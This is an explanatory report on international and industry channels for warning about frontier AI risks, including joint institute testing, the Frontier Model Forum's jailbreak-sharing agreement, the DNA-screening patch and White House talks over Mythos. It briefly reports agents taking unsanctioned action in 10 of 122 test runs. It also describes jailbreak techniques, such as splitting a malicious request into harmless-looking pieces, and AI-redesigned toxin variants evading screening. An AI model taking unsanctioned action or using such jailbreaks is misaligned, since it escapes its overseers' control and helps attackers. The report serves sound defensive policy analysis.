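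Grading the answers was also hard. The institutes used AI models as graders and had people check the results, but the people and the models sometimes disagreed. The AI graders' reliability depended partly on the language. A model may open with a polite refusal and then give the forbidden instructions anyway, and a grader that relies mainly on the opening will score this as safe. The participants concluded that they needed translations adapted to each culture, better-tested instructions for AI graders and clearer instructions for human graders.

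A third round, in the summer of 2025, tested agents. Singapore led tests of whether agents would leak sensitive information or help with fraud, and the UK led the tests on cybersecurity. Because agent testing was still so new, the participants treated the round mainly as a trial of their methods rather than a comparison of models. The United States is not listed as a participant in the second or third round, although it helped lead the first.

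Agents are harder to test consistently because they take many steps and can act differently on each run. In UK AISI's July incident, agents took unsanctioned action in 10 of 122 runs. If another institute had repeated the challenge only 10 times under the same conditions, it would have had about a 42% chance of seeing no unsanctioned action, assuming every run was equally risky. That assumption is a simplification because the runs used different models. The second institute could then have reported in good faith that it could not reproduce the British finding.

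The joint tests help governments prepare for an emergency. If a lab announces that its model can break into power stations, several governments will want to check the claim at once, and they will need to have agreed beforehand on how many runs to do, which tools to allow and how to count a success. Otherwise they could lose days arguing over scores that differ only because they tested the model differently.

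The joint rounds show less about how quickly the institutes could act, because the institutes had months to agree on methods and translate prompts. They also worked mostly with models that anyone could download, while an emergency may involve a model that its developer has not released. Foreign institutes would then depend for access on the developer, or on a government that already had it. In the US, developers decide whether to let CAISI test a model before release.

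In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. They dropped the word "safety" from the name, as the British and American institutes had earlier that year. The network published full papers on its second and third rounds in January 2026. The new name fits its public work, which still seems to be about how to measure models, with no procedure for responding to an incident.

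### Singapore, May 2026

Several of the institutes also sent people to a broader meeting in Singapore on 18 and 19 May 2026, the second International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. They include staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and the British, Japanese and South Korean institutes, as well as independent researchers who test models. All contributors gave their personal views rather than their employers'.

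The meeting showed that labs, governments and evaluators can spend two days together, even with Chinese and American companies in the same group. But they met to agree on research, and the resulting document is explicitly "not a policy document". It came out in July, two months after the meeting, which is quick for a research agenda but would be far too slow for a warning.

The contributors gave more weight to emergencies than they had in 2025. They added societal resilience as a main heading because the growing number of incidents showed that prevention was not enough. Under it they called for shared reporting of serious cyber incidents involving AI. They also concluded that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them.

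### Across borders

Few governments seem ready for the shared reporting that the scientists in Singapore wanted. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report from a China-based international organisation, assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August. Fewer than 30% of them, at most seven countries, had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The report found particularly clear gaps in joint exercises and in exchanging risk information across borders. The count would miss secret arrangements, so the true position may be somewhat better.

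The most important missing connection was between the United States and China. In September 2026 President Trump and President Xi met in Washington, and on 25 September the White House announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a follow-up exchange in November. According to the American account, the arrangements also included a channel for AI incidents.

Such a channel could be valuable because it is often hard to tell who is behind an attack. If an agent belonging to a Chinese company broke into an American power network, officials in Washington would urgently want to know whether anyone in Beijing had ordered it. They might be able to find out from the company's logs, but only the Chinese government could get those quickly. Chinese officials would face the same problem if an American company's agent attacked a network in China. The South Korean bank thefts pose a similar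 problem because the evidence is probably split between American and Chinese companies.

Each side would also have reason to doubt what the other said. A government that had ordered an attack could use the channel to blame a runaway agent. Even an honest government might not want to reveal how little control it had over its own companies. Analysts who spoke to ABC News for *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) thought substantial cooperation was unlikely soon, because both countries regard AI as central to their economic and military competition. They thought modest steps were possible, and a working telephone line would be one. It is unclear whether the November exchange took place.

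## The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement

The AI labs also have their own channel, which doesn't depend on who is left at CISA. It belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up in July 2023 to work on the safety and security of the most capable models. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, according to the Forum's *Publications* page. Those six companies were its only members in June 2026, and the Forum does not appear to have announced any change since.

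Several frontier developers are outside the agreement, including SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, maker of the Grok models), Mistral in France, and Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai in China. A warning shared through the Forum therefore reaches most leading American labs but no Chinese ones.

The members have at least agreed publicly on some risks. Each has published a safety framework that names advanced cyberattacks as a key risk, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026).

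### What members can share

The founders asked the Forum to set up trusted ways for companies, governments and others to share information about AI risks. The Forum took 20 months to produce an agreement, which covered only the companies. All six companies signed it in March 2025, after their experts and lawyers had spent about a year settling its scope and legal protections, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

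Sharing is voluntary, and only members can send or receive. An item has to fall into one of three categories:

- Vulnerabilities are ways of defeating a model's safeguards or making it malfunction, such as jailbreaks or tampering with its training data.
- Threats are attempts to break into a frontier model or manipulate it. A lab might share the name of a suspected attacker, or a technical trace that other labs can search for.
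- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping with a biological weapon or a cyberattack, or acting autonomously.

The threat category is narrower than its name suggests, because the Forum defines it as a threat to the model. In the invented water company case, lab B had suspended a customer who asked its model for pump-control scripts. That customer was a danger to the water company but had only asked the model questions, so it is unclear whether the agreement would let lab B send the details to lab A. If the customer had used a jailbreak to get the scripts, lab B could certainly share the jailbreak. The Forum may interpret its definition more broadly in practice. Even before the agreement, it had briefed members on lessons from OpenAI's threat intelligence reports.

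The agreement also limits what recipients can do with a shared item. The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, lists nine permitted uses, all for safety or security. For instance, a lab that receives a batch of jailbreak prompts can run them against its own model or use them to generate training examples that teach the model to refuse. It could not use them to show customers how easy it is to jailbreak a rival's model.

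Two likely needs in an emergency are missing from the list. It does mention incident response, but only in the sense of improving plans in advance. It also does not mention warning anyone outside the Forum, so a lab that learned from a rival about an attack on a hospital might need the rival's consent before calling the hospital. (The full agreement may provide for this, and the lab that made the discovery can presumably call the hospital itself.)

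The Forum has said little about how an item gets from one firm to the others. It describes legal and technical arrangements that protect trade secrets and keep the exchange within competition law, and says it brings together the teams who work on each risk. A researcher at lab A who finds a new jailbreak would probably first check, perhaps with a lawyer, that it fits one of the three categories. Lab A would then put the prompts in a system that only members can open. Researchers who work on the same problem at the other five firms would collect the prompts, test them on their own models and decide what to fix.

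The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, from February 2026, mentions "jailbreak repositories", which is consistent with this account. But outsiders can't tell whether the Forum's staff check items before passing them on, whether a sender can choose the recipients or stay anonymous, or how long sharing takes. Delays matter most in an emergency, because if a jailbreak takes a month to reach the other labs, criminals may already have it.

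### Sharing, reporting and response

The Forum wrote its May brief because people often treat information sharing, incident reporting and incident response as the same thing. It argues that a system that doesn't distinguish between them may be too broad to act on or too narrow to give regulators a useful overview.

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
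| When | continuously | after an incident, by a deadline | as soon as someone identifies an incident |
| Who | labs, researchers and governments tell each other | a company tells an authority | the lab's own teams, with outside help if needed |
| Purpose | to learn about risks and prevent harm | to let authorities see what is going wrong | to contain the damage and recover |

Suppose a lab discovers in May that users can get past its safeguards by splitting a request for malicious code into harmless-looking pieces. The trick hasn't hurt anyone yet, so the lab shares it with other labs. In June a criminal uses it to shut down a hospital's computers. The lab may now have a legal duty to report the incident to an authority. Apart from any report, its staff also have to close the criminal's account, repair the safeguard and help the hospital find out what happened.

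The Frontier Model Forum recommends deciding at the start of information sharing who needs to know what. Otherwise participants receive a lot of material that doesn't concern them, while an important warning may reach nobody because no one was assigned to receive it. The Forum also recommends defining reportable incidents by a specific threshold or type of harm, so that different companies would apply the definitions in the same way. Companies would mostly report near misses and odd signals through voluntary channels. The Forum recommends building up incident-response staff and procedures at the same time as any duty to report, starting with the teams that companies already have for ordinary incidents.

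The Forum also warns that reporting rules can discourage sharing. If telling a rival about a near miss means a lab must also report it to a regulator, the lab may tell nobody. This is a real risk, but lawmakers could avoid it by basing the duty to report on what happened, whether or not the lab has told anyone else.

The Forum's advice on deadlines calls for more caution because its members would have to meet them. It argues that deadlines should leave time for thorough analysis, because companies that have to explain an incident too early will send unreliable reports. But an authority doesn't need the full explanation on the first day, so a 24-hour deadline like California's can work if the company only has to report what it knows so far and can explain the cause later. In the invented example, the hospital would gain more from a partial warning that afternoon than from a complete one three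 weeks later.

### What the agreement has achieved

In its February update, the Forum reported that members had shared the kinds of information the agreement covers, and that this had helped them make their models safer. In May it claimed "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". It did not name a lab, a piece of shared information or an improvement on either occasion.

Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, gave Congress much the same account on 4 June. In his written statement to a House subcommittee, *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), he said that the Forum had "successfully established" its sharing mechanism. He listed this before more than $10 million in funding for security research and evaluations, and before the Forum's work on standards. He gave no example of anything shared through the mechanism and referred the subcommittee to the Forum's own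 February update for details. The claim may be true, but the subcommittee had no independent evidence for it.

There seems to be no public evidence that an item shared through the Forum led another lab to act. In the clearest early example of sharing, which predates the agreement, the Forum arranged for researchers at other firms to hear about several jailbreaks that Anthropic had found. The Forum has not said what those researchers did next. Anthropic also published the jailbreaks, so the researchers could have learned about them anyway, though perhaps later.

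More recently, in April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three labs were using the Forum to share information about "adversarial distillation". In distillation, a developer puts many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. Someone who spread the questions across three labs might escape notice at each of them, so comparing records would help the labs. But a joint effort to detect copying is not quite the same as one lab blocking an account because of a tip from another.

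The labs also lose money when competitors copy their models. Meserole argued that copying is a security problem too, because the copy acquires the original's abilities without its safeguards. If the copy's developer releases it openly, criminals can use it and no company can cut them off. He is right about the danger, but copying is the easiest kind of problem for rivals to cooperate on, because it hurts them all and none has to admit a mistake. Their cooperation on it is therefore weak evidence that a lab would warn the others about an embarrassing failure of its own.

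The Forum has also published a joint scale for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, which might make sharing more useful. As it explains in *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, assessors give separate scores from zero to three for how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. The attacker's gain matters most, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*. A jailbreak that only helped someone flood a website with traffic might score zero for gain, because criminals can already buy that service.

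A lab that received ten jailbreaks at once could use a scale like this to decide which to repair first. Anthropic and its partners had drafted a similar scale earlier in the year. The Forum is still testing whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings, and is taking comments until 21 December. Tom's Hardware reports that the Forum advises against relying on the scale in the meantime. Representatives of five members praised the scale in the announcement, which does not quote Meta.

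### Secrecy

The Forum has sound reasons for keeping the contents of its channel secret. A working jailbreak is as useful to an attacker as to a defender. Members also want to protect their trade secrets, and the Forum argues that members will stop sharing if they expect sharing to lead to fines or lawsuits, or to help a competitor.

These reasons apply less well to figures on how much members use the channel. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) asks the labs to use it heavily and to publish how much they do. An annual count of items shared, and of how many led to a fix, would help attackers very little. Separate counts for each lab could be unfair, since readers might conclude that the company with the most reports had the weakest models when its staff were simply more candid. The Forum could avoid this by publishing only combined totals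 for all six.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave also explain how a finding can be held up before it reaches the Forum. An outside researcher who gets a model to describe how to make a chemical weapon can apply to report it through Anthropic's or OpenAI's reward programme, but has to sign a confidentiality agreement. If the same method works on Google's model, it is unclear whether the researcher can tell Google. Google may then have to wait for the lab that received the report to pass it on.

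SpaceXAI is not a member, so it would not hear about the trick through the Forum. Even if it joined, it might not respond to the Forum's warnings. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed the company about a jailbreak, with evidence that it produced step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. In February the Forum said it intended to try sharing with frontier developers outside its membership, but it does not seem to have announced a participant yet.

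Barton-Cooper and Gleave would like an independent clearinghouse to take over some of this work. Anyone could send it a jailbreak at any time. Its staff would grade the finding, then notify every affected lab and the relevant government bodies at once, giving them a limited period to fix the problem before the researcher could publish. They model it on CERT, the centre that contacted software makers about the DNS flaw in 2008. The main advantage is that a lab could no longer keep a finding from the others. But the clearinghouse would also hold a large collection of working jailbreaks, so it would need very good security.

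### Who pays and who is missing

No government agency or independent evaluator is a member of the Forum. Meserole describes it as "industry-supported", and it has the same tax status as American trade associations, although it has a policy against lobbying. The companies that fund it also decide what to tell each other, and there is no outside member to question a company that withholds a dangerous finding.

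One advantage of this arrangement is that engineers may speak more freely to people who can't fine their employer. A regulator's presence would also worry the labs' lawyers. Labs could keep their own channel and use a separate one for governments. Meserole told the subcommittee that many developers already had voluntary channels to the US government, including CAISI. He urged lawmakers to strengthen existing channels before creating new ones, because trusted relationships work faster than new institutions. He also asked for clearer guidance on what companies can share with each other, and on when an agency might have to disclose what a company had told it in confidence.

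His advice to build on existing channels also favours his own organisation, and it depends on the government's side of those channels working. CISA has lost staff and contacts, which suggests that part of the government's side is not working.

Meserole's account of the past two years shows another limit of a private channel. He argued that the hacking abilities of models such as Anthropic's Mythos should not have surprised anyone. In 2025 researchers at Berkeley had used AI models to find 15 previously unknown flaws in open-source software, and Google's AI agent had found about 20 more by that summer. But he thought policymakers had paid little attention to the trend. Someone whose job was to explain it to officials might have helped, but sharing the results among six companies would not have, because they were already public.

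### What outside reviewers make of the labs

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the nearest thing to an independent score. The institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, asked a panel of seven experts to grade nine AI companies. One of its six headings is information sharing:

| Company | In the Forum? | Grade for information sharing |
|---|---|---|
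| Anthropic | yes | B+ |
| OpenAI | yes | B- |
| Google DeepMind | yes | B- |
| Meta | yes | D+ |
| Alibaba Cloud, xAI, Z.ai | no | D |
| DeepSeek, Mistral | no | D- |

All four Forum members did better than the five companies outside it, but the agreement may not have contributed to this, because a company could get a good grade without ever warning a rival. Only one of the ten indicators under the heading covers reporting serious incidents to governments and other companies. Others cover publishing the standing instructions a company gives its models, signing the EU code of practice and answering the institute's own questionnaire.

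The Future of Life Institute relied mainly on public information and could not verify what companies told it, so even frequent use of a confidential channel would hardly affect its grades. It did not grade Amazon or Microsoft, and it stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before the labs disclosed that summer's agent break-ins. It recommended that OpenAI commit to notifying authorities when a model crosses one of the company's own risk thresholds.

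## Biological threats: the DNA-screening repair and expert meetings

In 2023, two Microsoft researchers found a weakness in the checks that DNA manufacturers run on their orders. They spent the next two years working with competing companies, a non-profit and government officials, first to close most of the gap and then to decide how much to publish. Outsiders can trace this warning to the repair that followed, which they cannot do when one lab warns another through the Frontier Model Forum.

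A scientist who wants to study a protein usually starts by ordering the DNA that encodes it. Companies such as Twist Bioscience make the DNA and ship it within days, but first they check who the customer is and run the order through software that looks for similarities to known toxins and pathogens. This screening is one of the few chances to stop a dangerous design before it becomes a physical substance. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes how American practice developed piecemeal after scientists synthesised poliovirus in 2002.

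### Finding the gap

While preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity in October 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, asked his colleague Bruce Wittmann whether freely available AI tools could redesign a known toxin so that DNA-screening software would miss it. They generated thousands of variants of the toxin ricin, only as computer files. According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, they then asked two DNA manufacturers, Twist and Integrated DNA Technologies, to run the files through their screening, and the variants passed undetected.

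*Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025), an article in MIT's student newspaper *The Tech*, reports that four companies took part in this first test. It may have merged two stages, since Horvitz's project page, *The Paraphrase Project*, also mentions four companies in its summary of the later *Science* paper.

Horvitz and Wittmann finished their report on 27 October and quietly showed it to a few trusted contacts, some of them in government. On Microsoft's research podcast, Horvitz recalled that a biosecurity official at the White House science office called it the first "zero day" in AI and biosecurity, meaning a weakness that defenders don't yet know about. According to The Tech, Greg McKelvey, then biosecurity lead at the National Security Council, came to the workshop with the paper in hand and advised Horvitz not to distribute it. These may be two officials, or one whose post someone misremembered,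 but either way the White House seems to have learned of the report very early.

Horvitz took advice from Microsoft's security chief, Charlie Bell, and organised the work like that of a computer emergency response team, the kind of group that had handled the DNS flaw in 2008. The team had to decide whom it could safely tell, and reasoned that it could include anyone who already had the tools and expertise to repeat the experiment within a few hours.

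The 12 contributors came from eight organisations: Microsoft, the two DNA manufacturers, three makers or testers of screening software, a British university and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit. None worked for a government agency or any frontier lab except Microsoft. The other labs' absence probably mattered little, because the design tools were open-source programs that no lab could have switched off.

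### Repairing the software

The software makers wrote patches, and Microsoft's researchers tested them by acting as attackers again. The first patches caught the ricin variants. But a patch that recognises one toxin may not recognise another, so the team widened the test to 72 proteins (62 toxins, most of them under export controls, and 10 viral proteins). This produced more than 75,000 variants, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*.

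The team didn't make any of the proteins. They used software to predict which variants were most likely to work like the originals, and judged the screening tools mainly on those. Before the patches, results varied greatly between tools, and Wittmann recalled that in some cases the software flagged barely any of these variants. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues reported in *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* that the patched tools caught 97% of them on average.

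That average could hide a weak tool, since three tools at 99% and one at 91% would give the same figure. It also excludes variants that the software rated as unlikely to work, and some of those ratings may be wrong. Many of the 3% that the tools missed may be harmless, though, because a redesigned protein can look functional in a computer model but do nothing in a cell. Only laboratory tests could settle this, and making thousands of possible toxins would have been reckless.

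The repair covers altered versions of proteins already known to be dangerous. Tessa Alexanian, the technical lead at IBBIS, said on the podcast that "the clock is ticking down" on this approach, because AI tools are getting better at designing proteins that do a particular job without copying a known protein. An outside expert quoted by the Science Media Centre also thought predicting future dangerous proteins would be a significant challenge.

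Several members of the original team have since joined researchers at a US government standards institute to argue for screening orders by protein function. In *Beyond Sequence Similarity*, Able, Alexanian and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that scientists would first have to agree on which functions are dangerous and collect more experimental evidence about them. In the meantime, the software needs regular testing. In October 2025, James Diggans, who runs biosecurity at Twist, said he wanted to repeat the exercise every six months. The AI tools the team had used were already two years old by then. In July 2026, Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) said only that upgraded screening detects "some" AI-altered sequences.

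### Telling the industry, then the public

In about July 2024, nine months after the discovery, the team told the International Gene Synthesis Consortium about the weakness and the repair at the same time, and where to get the updated software. The consortium has more than 40 member companies and organisations in ten countries, which often compete for customers but agree on screening practices. Diggans said that the members were grateful. He is not neutral, since he chairs the consortium and helped run the project, but the claim is easy to believe. A manufacturer that unknowingly shipped a toxin would damage the whole industry, so its rivals had good reason to want it protected.

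There seems to be no public count of how many companies installed the patches. Many DNS servers went unpatched in 2008, and a DNA manufacturer outside the consortium may likewise have been slow to hear about this repair. In 2024 the US government drew up a framework to steer federal research money towards manufacturers that screen their orders, but it was rewriting the framework when the podcast came out. The Forum's July brief cites an open letter from June 2026 that called for mandatory screening, which suggests that screening was still optional for some manufacturers.

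Publishing the work was harder than repairing the software. The team spent weeks consulting government agencies and biosecurity experts, and got contradictory advice. Some thought that nobody should ever release information of this kind, while others thought that nobody could build defences without it. According to The Tech, *Science* rejected the first submission because the description was too vague for others to reproduce the study. (Horvitz's version is milder: the reviewers asked for some of the sensitive details that the team had withheld.)

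The team and the journal eventually agreed that IBBIS would control access to the most sensitive material, which the team sorted into three tiers:

- the altered protein sequences
- the same sequences, with a record of which ones the software had caught
- the computer code

Alexanian judged each tier by how much it would help someone who wanted to do harm, beyond what that person could already find or build. Applicants need a reason for wanting the data and either a link to a recognisable institution or a good explanation for not having one. If IBBIS turns someone down, it gives its reasons and the applicant can dispute them. Horvitz endowed the arrangement, according to The Tech, and it has no end date.

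There was no such system for the bird flu papers of 2012, but this time a non-profit agreed to run one. The paper came out on 2 October 2025 and included a good deal of information that the team had left out of its preprint ten months earlier.

### Can AI help a beginner in the laboratory?

Making a toxin takes much more than redesigning it on a computer. In June 2026 the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI jointly called for laws to stop people using AI to create bioweapons. They warned that AI systems "outperform PhD-level virologists" on many questions in biotechnology, according to Semafor's *AI executives make rare collective warning on bioweapons threat*. But someone who gets excellent answers may still fail at the laboratory work, and the AI labs had helped pay for a trial that measured this.

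The Frontier Model Forum announced in *Latest from the FMF* that it was funding a large laboratory study with Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works on preventing pandemics. The study would compare beginners who had help from AI with beginners who had only the internet. Active Site, a research non-profit, has since published a trial that fits this description and thanks both funders, so it is very probably the same study. The labs seem to have cooperated fairly loosely. They paid through the Forum, and Active Site ran the trial on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

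*Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports a study in which Active Site recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them science and engineering undergraduates. Active Site randomly assigned half of them to use only the internet. The others could also use AI models, with the filters that normally block dangerous requests switched off. Everyone worked independently with low-risk materials over eight weeks, starting in late June 2025. The scientists who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

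The main measure was whether a participant completed all three "core" tasks, which resemble stages in building a virus.

| Task | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring tiny amounts of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling pieces of DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a low-risk virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

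On the main measure, this comes to about four people with AI and five without, so the difference means very little. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. Active Site concluded that AI probably had no large effect, which surprised many experts.

That conclusion depends on what counts as large. Active Site estimated that AI multiplied the average beginner's chance of success by between 0.69 and 2.4. The low end would mean that AI hinders beginners, while the high end would mean that it more than doubles the number who succeed, which would worry most security officials. The trial is therefore better evidence against a dramatic effect than against a moderate one, and it didn't measure how much AI helps trained microbiologists. It was still a big improvement on earlier hands-on studies, which *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes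 as rare and either very short or limited to ten participants at most.

The Forum had promised that an independent board of biosafety and national security experts would review the findings and decide when to release them. Active Site's ten-member advisory board includes Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director. The two boards may be different, but if they are the same, the review was not fully independent of the companies whose models were tested. There is no sign that this affected the results.

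### Asilomar again, in April 2026

On 8 and 9 April 2026, the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies brought more than 100 experts to Asilomar, where biologists had met in 1975, to discuss how AI might change nuclear and biological risks. *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that they came from universities, think tanks, national laboratories, governments and the AI industry. Anthropic had announced the day before the meeting that it was restricting access to Mythos, but the organisers must have planned it long before that, so the meeting was not a response to the announcement.

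Ten weeks later the organisers published seven principles, which Berke, Herzog and colleagues (2026) set out in *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security*. In brief:

1. AI must strengthen the barriers against the use of nuclear and biological weapons.
2. People must keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons.
3. AI governance must support non-proliferation and reduce the danger of escalation.
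4. AI developers must assess dangerous capabilities before release, and support stronger oversight as risks grow.
5. People must remain accountable when they use AI to monitor nuclear or biological activities, and must protect sensitive information.
6. Governance must include all countries and share the benefits of AI.
7. AI must not enable disinformation about these weapons, or attacks on nuclear and biological facilities.

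The conference secretariat adopted the principles, so they don't commit the labs or governments whose staff attended. The fourth principle is the most relevant to labs, but the leading labs already test their models for biological risks. It sets no level of danger at which a lab must hold back a model, and doesn't specify whom the lab should warn. The NIH was able to build the 1975 containment levels into its grant conditions, but a funder or regulator would find little to copy in the 2026 text. The secretariat calls the text a first statement, open to refinement, so later versions may be more specific.

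Herzog and colleagues also want a standing forum in which developers and outside security experts decide together which new capabilities need scrutiny or limits, since labs cannot judge the danger alone. Follow-up work includes an *Arms Control Today* article on why the process is needed, listed in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Douglas Shaw Articles*. It is unclear whether any lab or government has adopted the principles.

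The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, has got scientists from rival countries to agree on a *Statement on Biosecurity Risks*. Its signatories come from Princeton, Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, among others, though they signed as individuals.

The British government went further than statements in October 2026, when it announced an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in computing credits and other support from OpenAI and Anthropic. Google DeepMind will work with it on research. (Reid (2026), *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, gives the sums in euros, but the government text carried by The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* gives them in pounds.) The new body will start by working to detect outbreaks earlier and develop vaccines and treatments faster. It doesn't seem designed to review a lab's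 dangerous finding at short notice, although its staff would be useful to invite to such a review.

### Why biological reviews take longer

Even a discussion among experts can take a long time to reach the public. In June 2025 the Federation of American Scientists and the Future of Life Institute held a roundtable for people from universities, companies and government. The findings appeared the following January in Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026). The cyber cases moved faster:

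| Case | Measured from | Measured to | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI agent incident, 2026 | discovery | public report | 1 week |
| DNS flaw, 2008 | first private warning | joint patch | 16 weeks |
| DNA screening | first report | disclosure to the industry | about 9 months |
| DNA screening | first report | paper in *Science* | 23 months |
| Beginners' laboratory trial | first day | published paper | 7 to 8 months |
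| Experts' roundtable | meeting | published findings | about 7 months |

Slow laboratory work explains part of the difference. In a Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), Jasper Götting of SecureBio, which tests models for AI companies, said that a jump in cyber capabilities is easy to detect, while detecting one in biology would typically take "costly and slow wet-lab experiments". UK AISI could run its hacking challenge many times on computers. Active Site needed eight weeks to test its 153 beginners, and AI companies released new models during that time. Active Site gave the AI group access to GPT-5 on day 28 and to Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35 of the 39-day study. Some evidence would be unavailable even with more time because, as Steph Guerra of the think tank RAND pointed out, nobody can run a test in which someone actually builds a bioweapon.

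The team spent the nine months before the DNA-screening disclosure testing more proteins and repairing several companies' software, while limiting how many people knew. It did no laboratory work in that time. The further delay before publication came more from deciding what was safe to reveal.

There is also no obvious date for releasing hazardous biological details, as the flu experts in Geneva had found. A method for making a pathogen more dangerous may stay useful to an attacker for decades, and IBBIS has to guard its data indefinitely. Anyone who calls an urgent meeting on a biological finding therefore has to think harder about whom to invite and what notes they can take home.

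Horvitz imagined screening updates arriving in the background like those for Windows, and the 2024 patches worked much like that. But while software engineers can remove the weakness itself, these patches only repaired a checkpoint. They would do nothing about a toxin someone had already made or DNA from a manufacturer that doesn't screen its orders. People vulnerable to a new virus need a vaccine or a treatment, which take far longer to develop and distribute than a patch.

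Defenders have one advantage in biology because, as Alexanian pointed out, a biological design can't hurt anyone until somebody makes it. That leaves a chance to stop it after an AI has produced the design. Members of an emergency meeting could use that time, but they would have to act before they had laboratory proof. They could ask DNA manufacturers to watch for certain orders, and AI labs could restrict their models the same day.

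Anthropic already restricts its models in this way. In September 2026 its leading model, Fable, was passing most requests about biology and chemistry to the older Opus 4.8, which the company considered safer for those subjects. Such restrictions also affect people working on vaccines and antidotes, who often need the same information as someone building a weapon. The experts at the meeting might well disagree about whether the danger justified hindering this work. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, told the Financial Times that scientists had not yet agreed on how much risk AI poses in biology.

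## White House meetings with AI companies, April to November 2026

On 7 April 2026, before it restricted Fable over biology, Anthropic announced that it would keep its most advanced model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public because of hacking risks. Over the next eight months, the White House held calls, lunches and negotiations with the leading labs about how to handle such models.

### April and May: calls, banks and a cancelled signing

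Anthropic said that its general-purpose model Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious software weaknesses, including some in every major operating system and web browser. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026), an independent software developer, accepted the company's case for giving the industry time to prepare.

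Anthropic instead gave the model to selected defenders under a programme called Project Glasswing. The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic announces Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, but not OpenAI or Meta. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic feared large AI-driven cyberattacks within the year.

The programme followed the approach of the 2008 DNS repair, in which the people who maintained the software learned of the flaw first. Unlike Kaminsky, who had one flaw and a release date, Glasswing's partners had thousands of flaws and no obvious day on which the secrecy could end. Within weeks, unauthorised users had gained access to the Mythos model through an outside vendor, according to TheWrap. By then about 40 companies had access, and the administration had reportedly asked Anthropic to stop adding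 more.

Anthropic was already discussing its Mythos model with US officials when it made the announcement, according to a company statement quoted in Piracy Monitor's *AI Platforms*. Vice President JD Vance, who had until then championed deregulating AI, grew worried after a White House briefing on the model. Later in April he held a conference call with Elon Musk and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, and told them, "We all need to work together on this."

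Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent separately called the heads of Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Citigroup, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs to a closed meeting in Washington about AI and cybersecurity. TheWrap mentions no lab at that meeting and no bank on Vance's call. At least four of the five banks had access to Mythos, so they could ask Anthropic questions directly, while a small bank outside Glasswing could not.

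On 17 April, Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The two sides were fighting in court at the time. The Pentagon had declared the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described the meeting as a possible thaw in relations. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026) reported that the White House called it "productive and constructive" and promised more talks with Anthropic and other labs. It also reported that the government wanted wider access to Mythos for itself.

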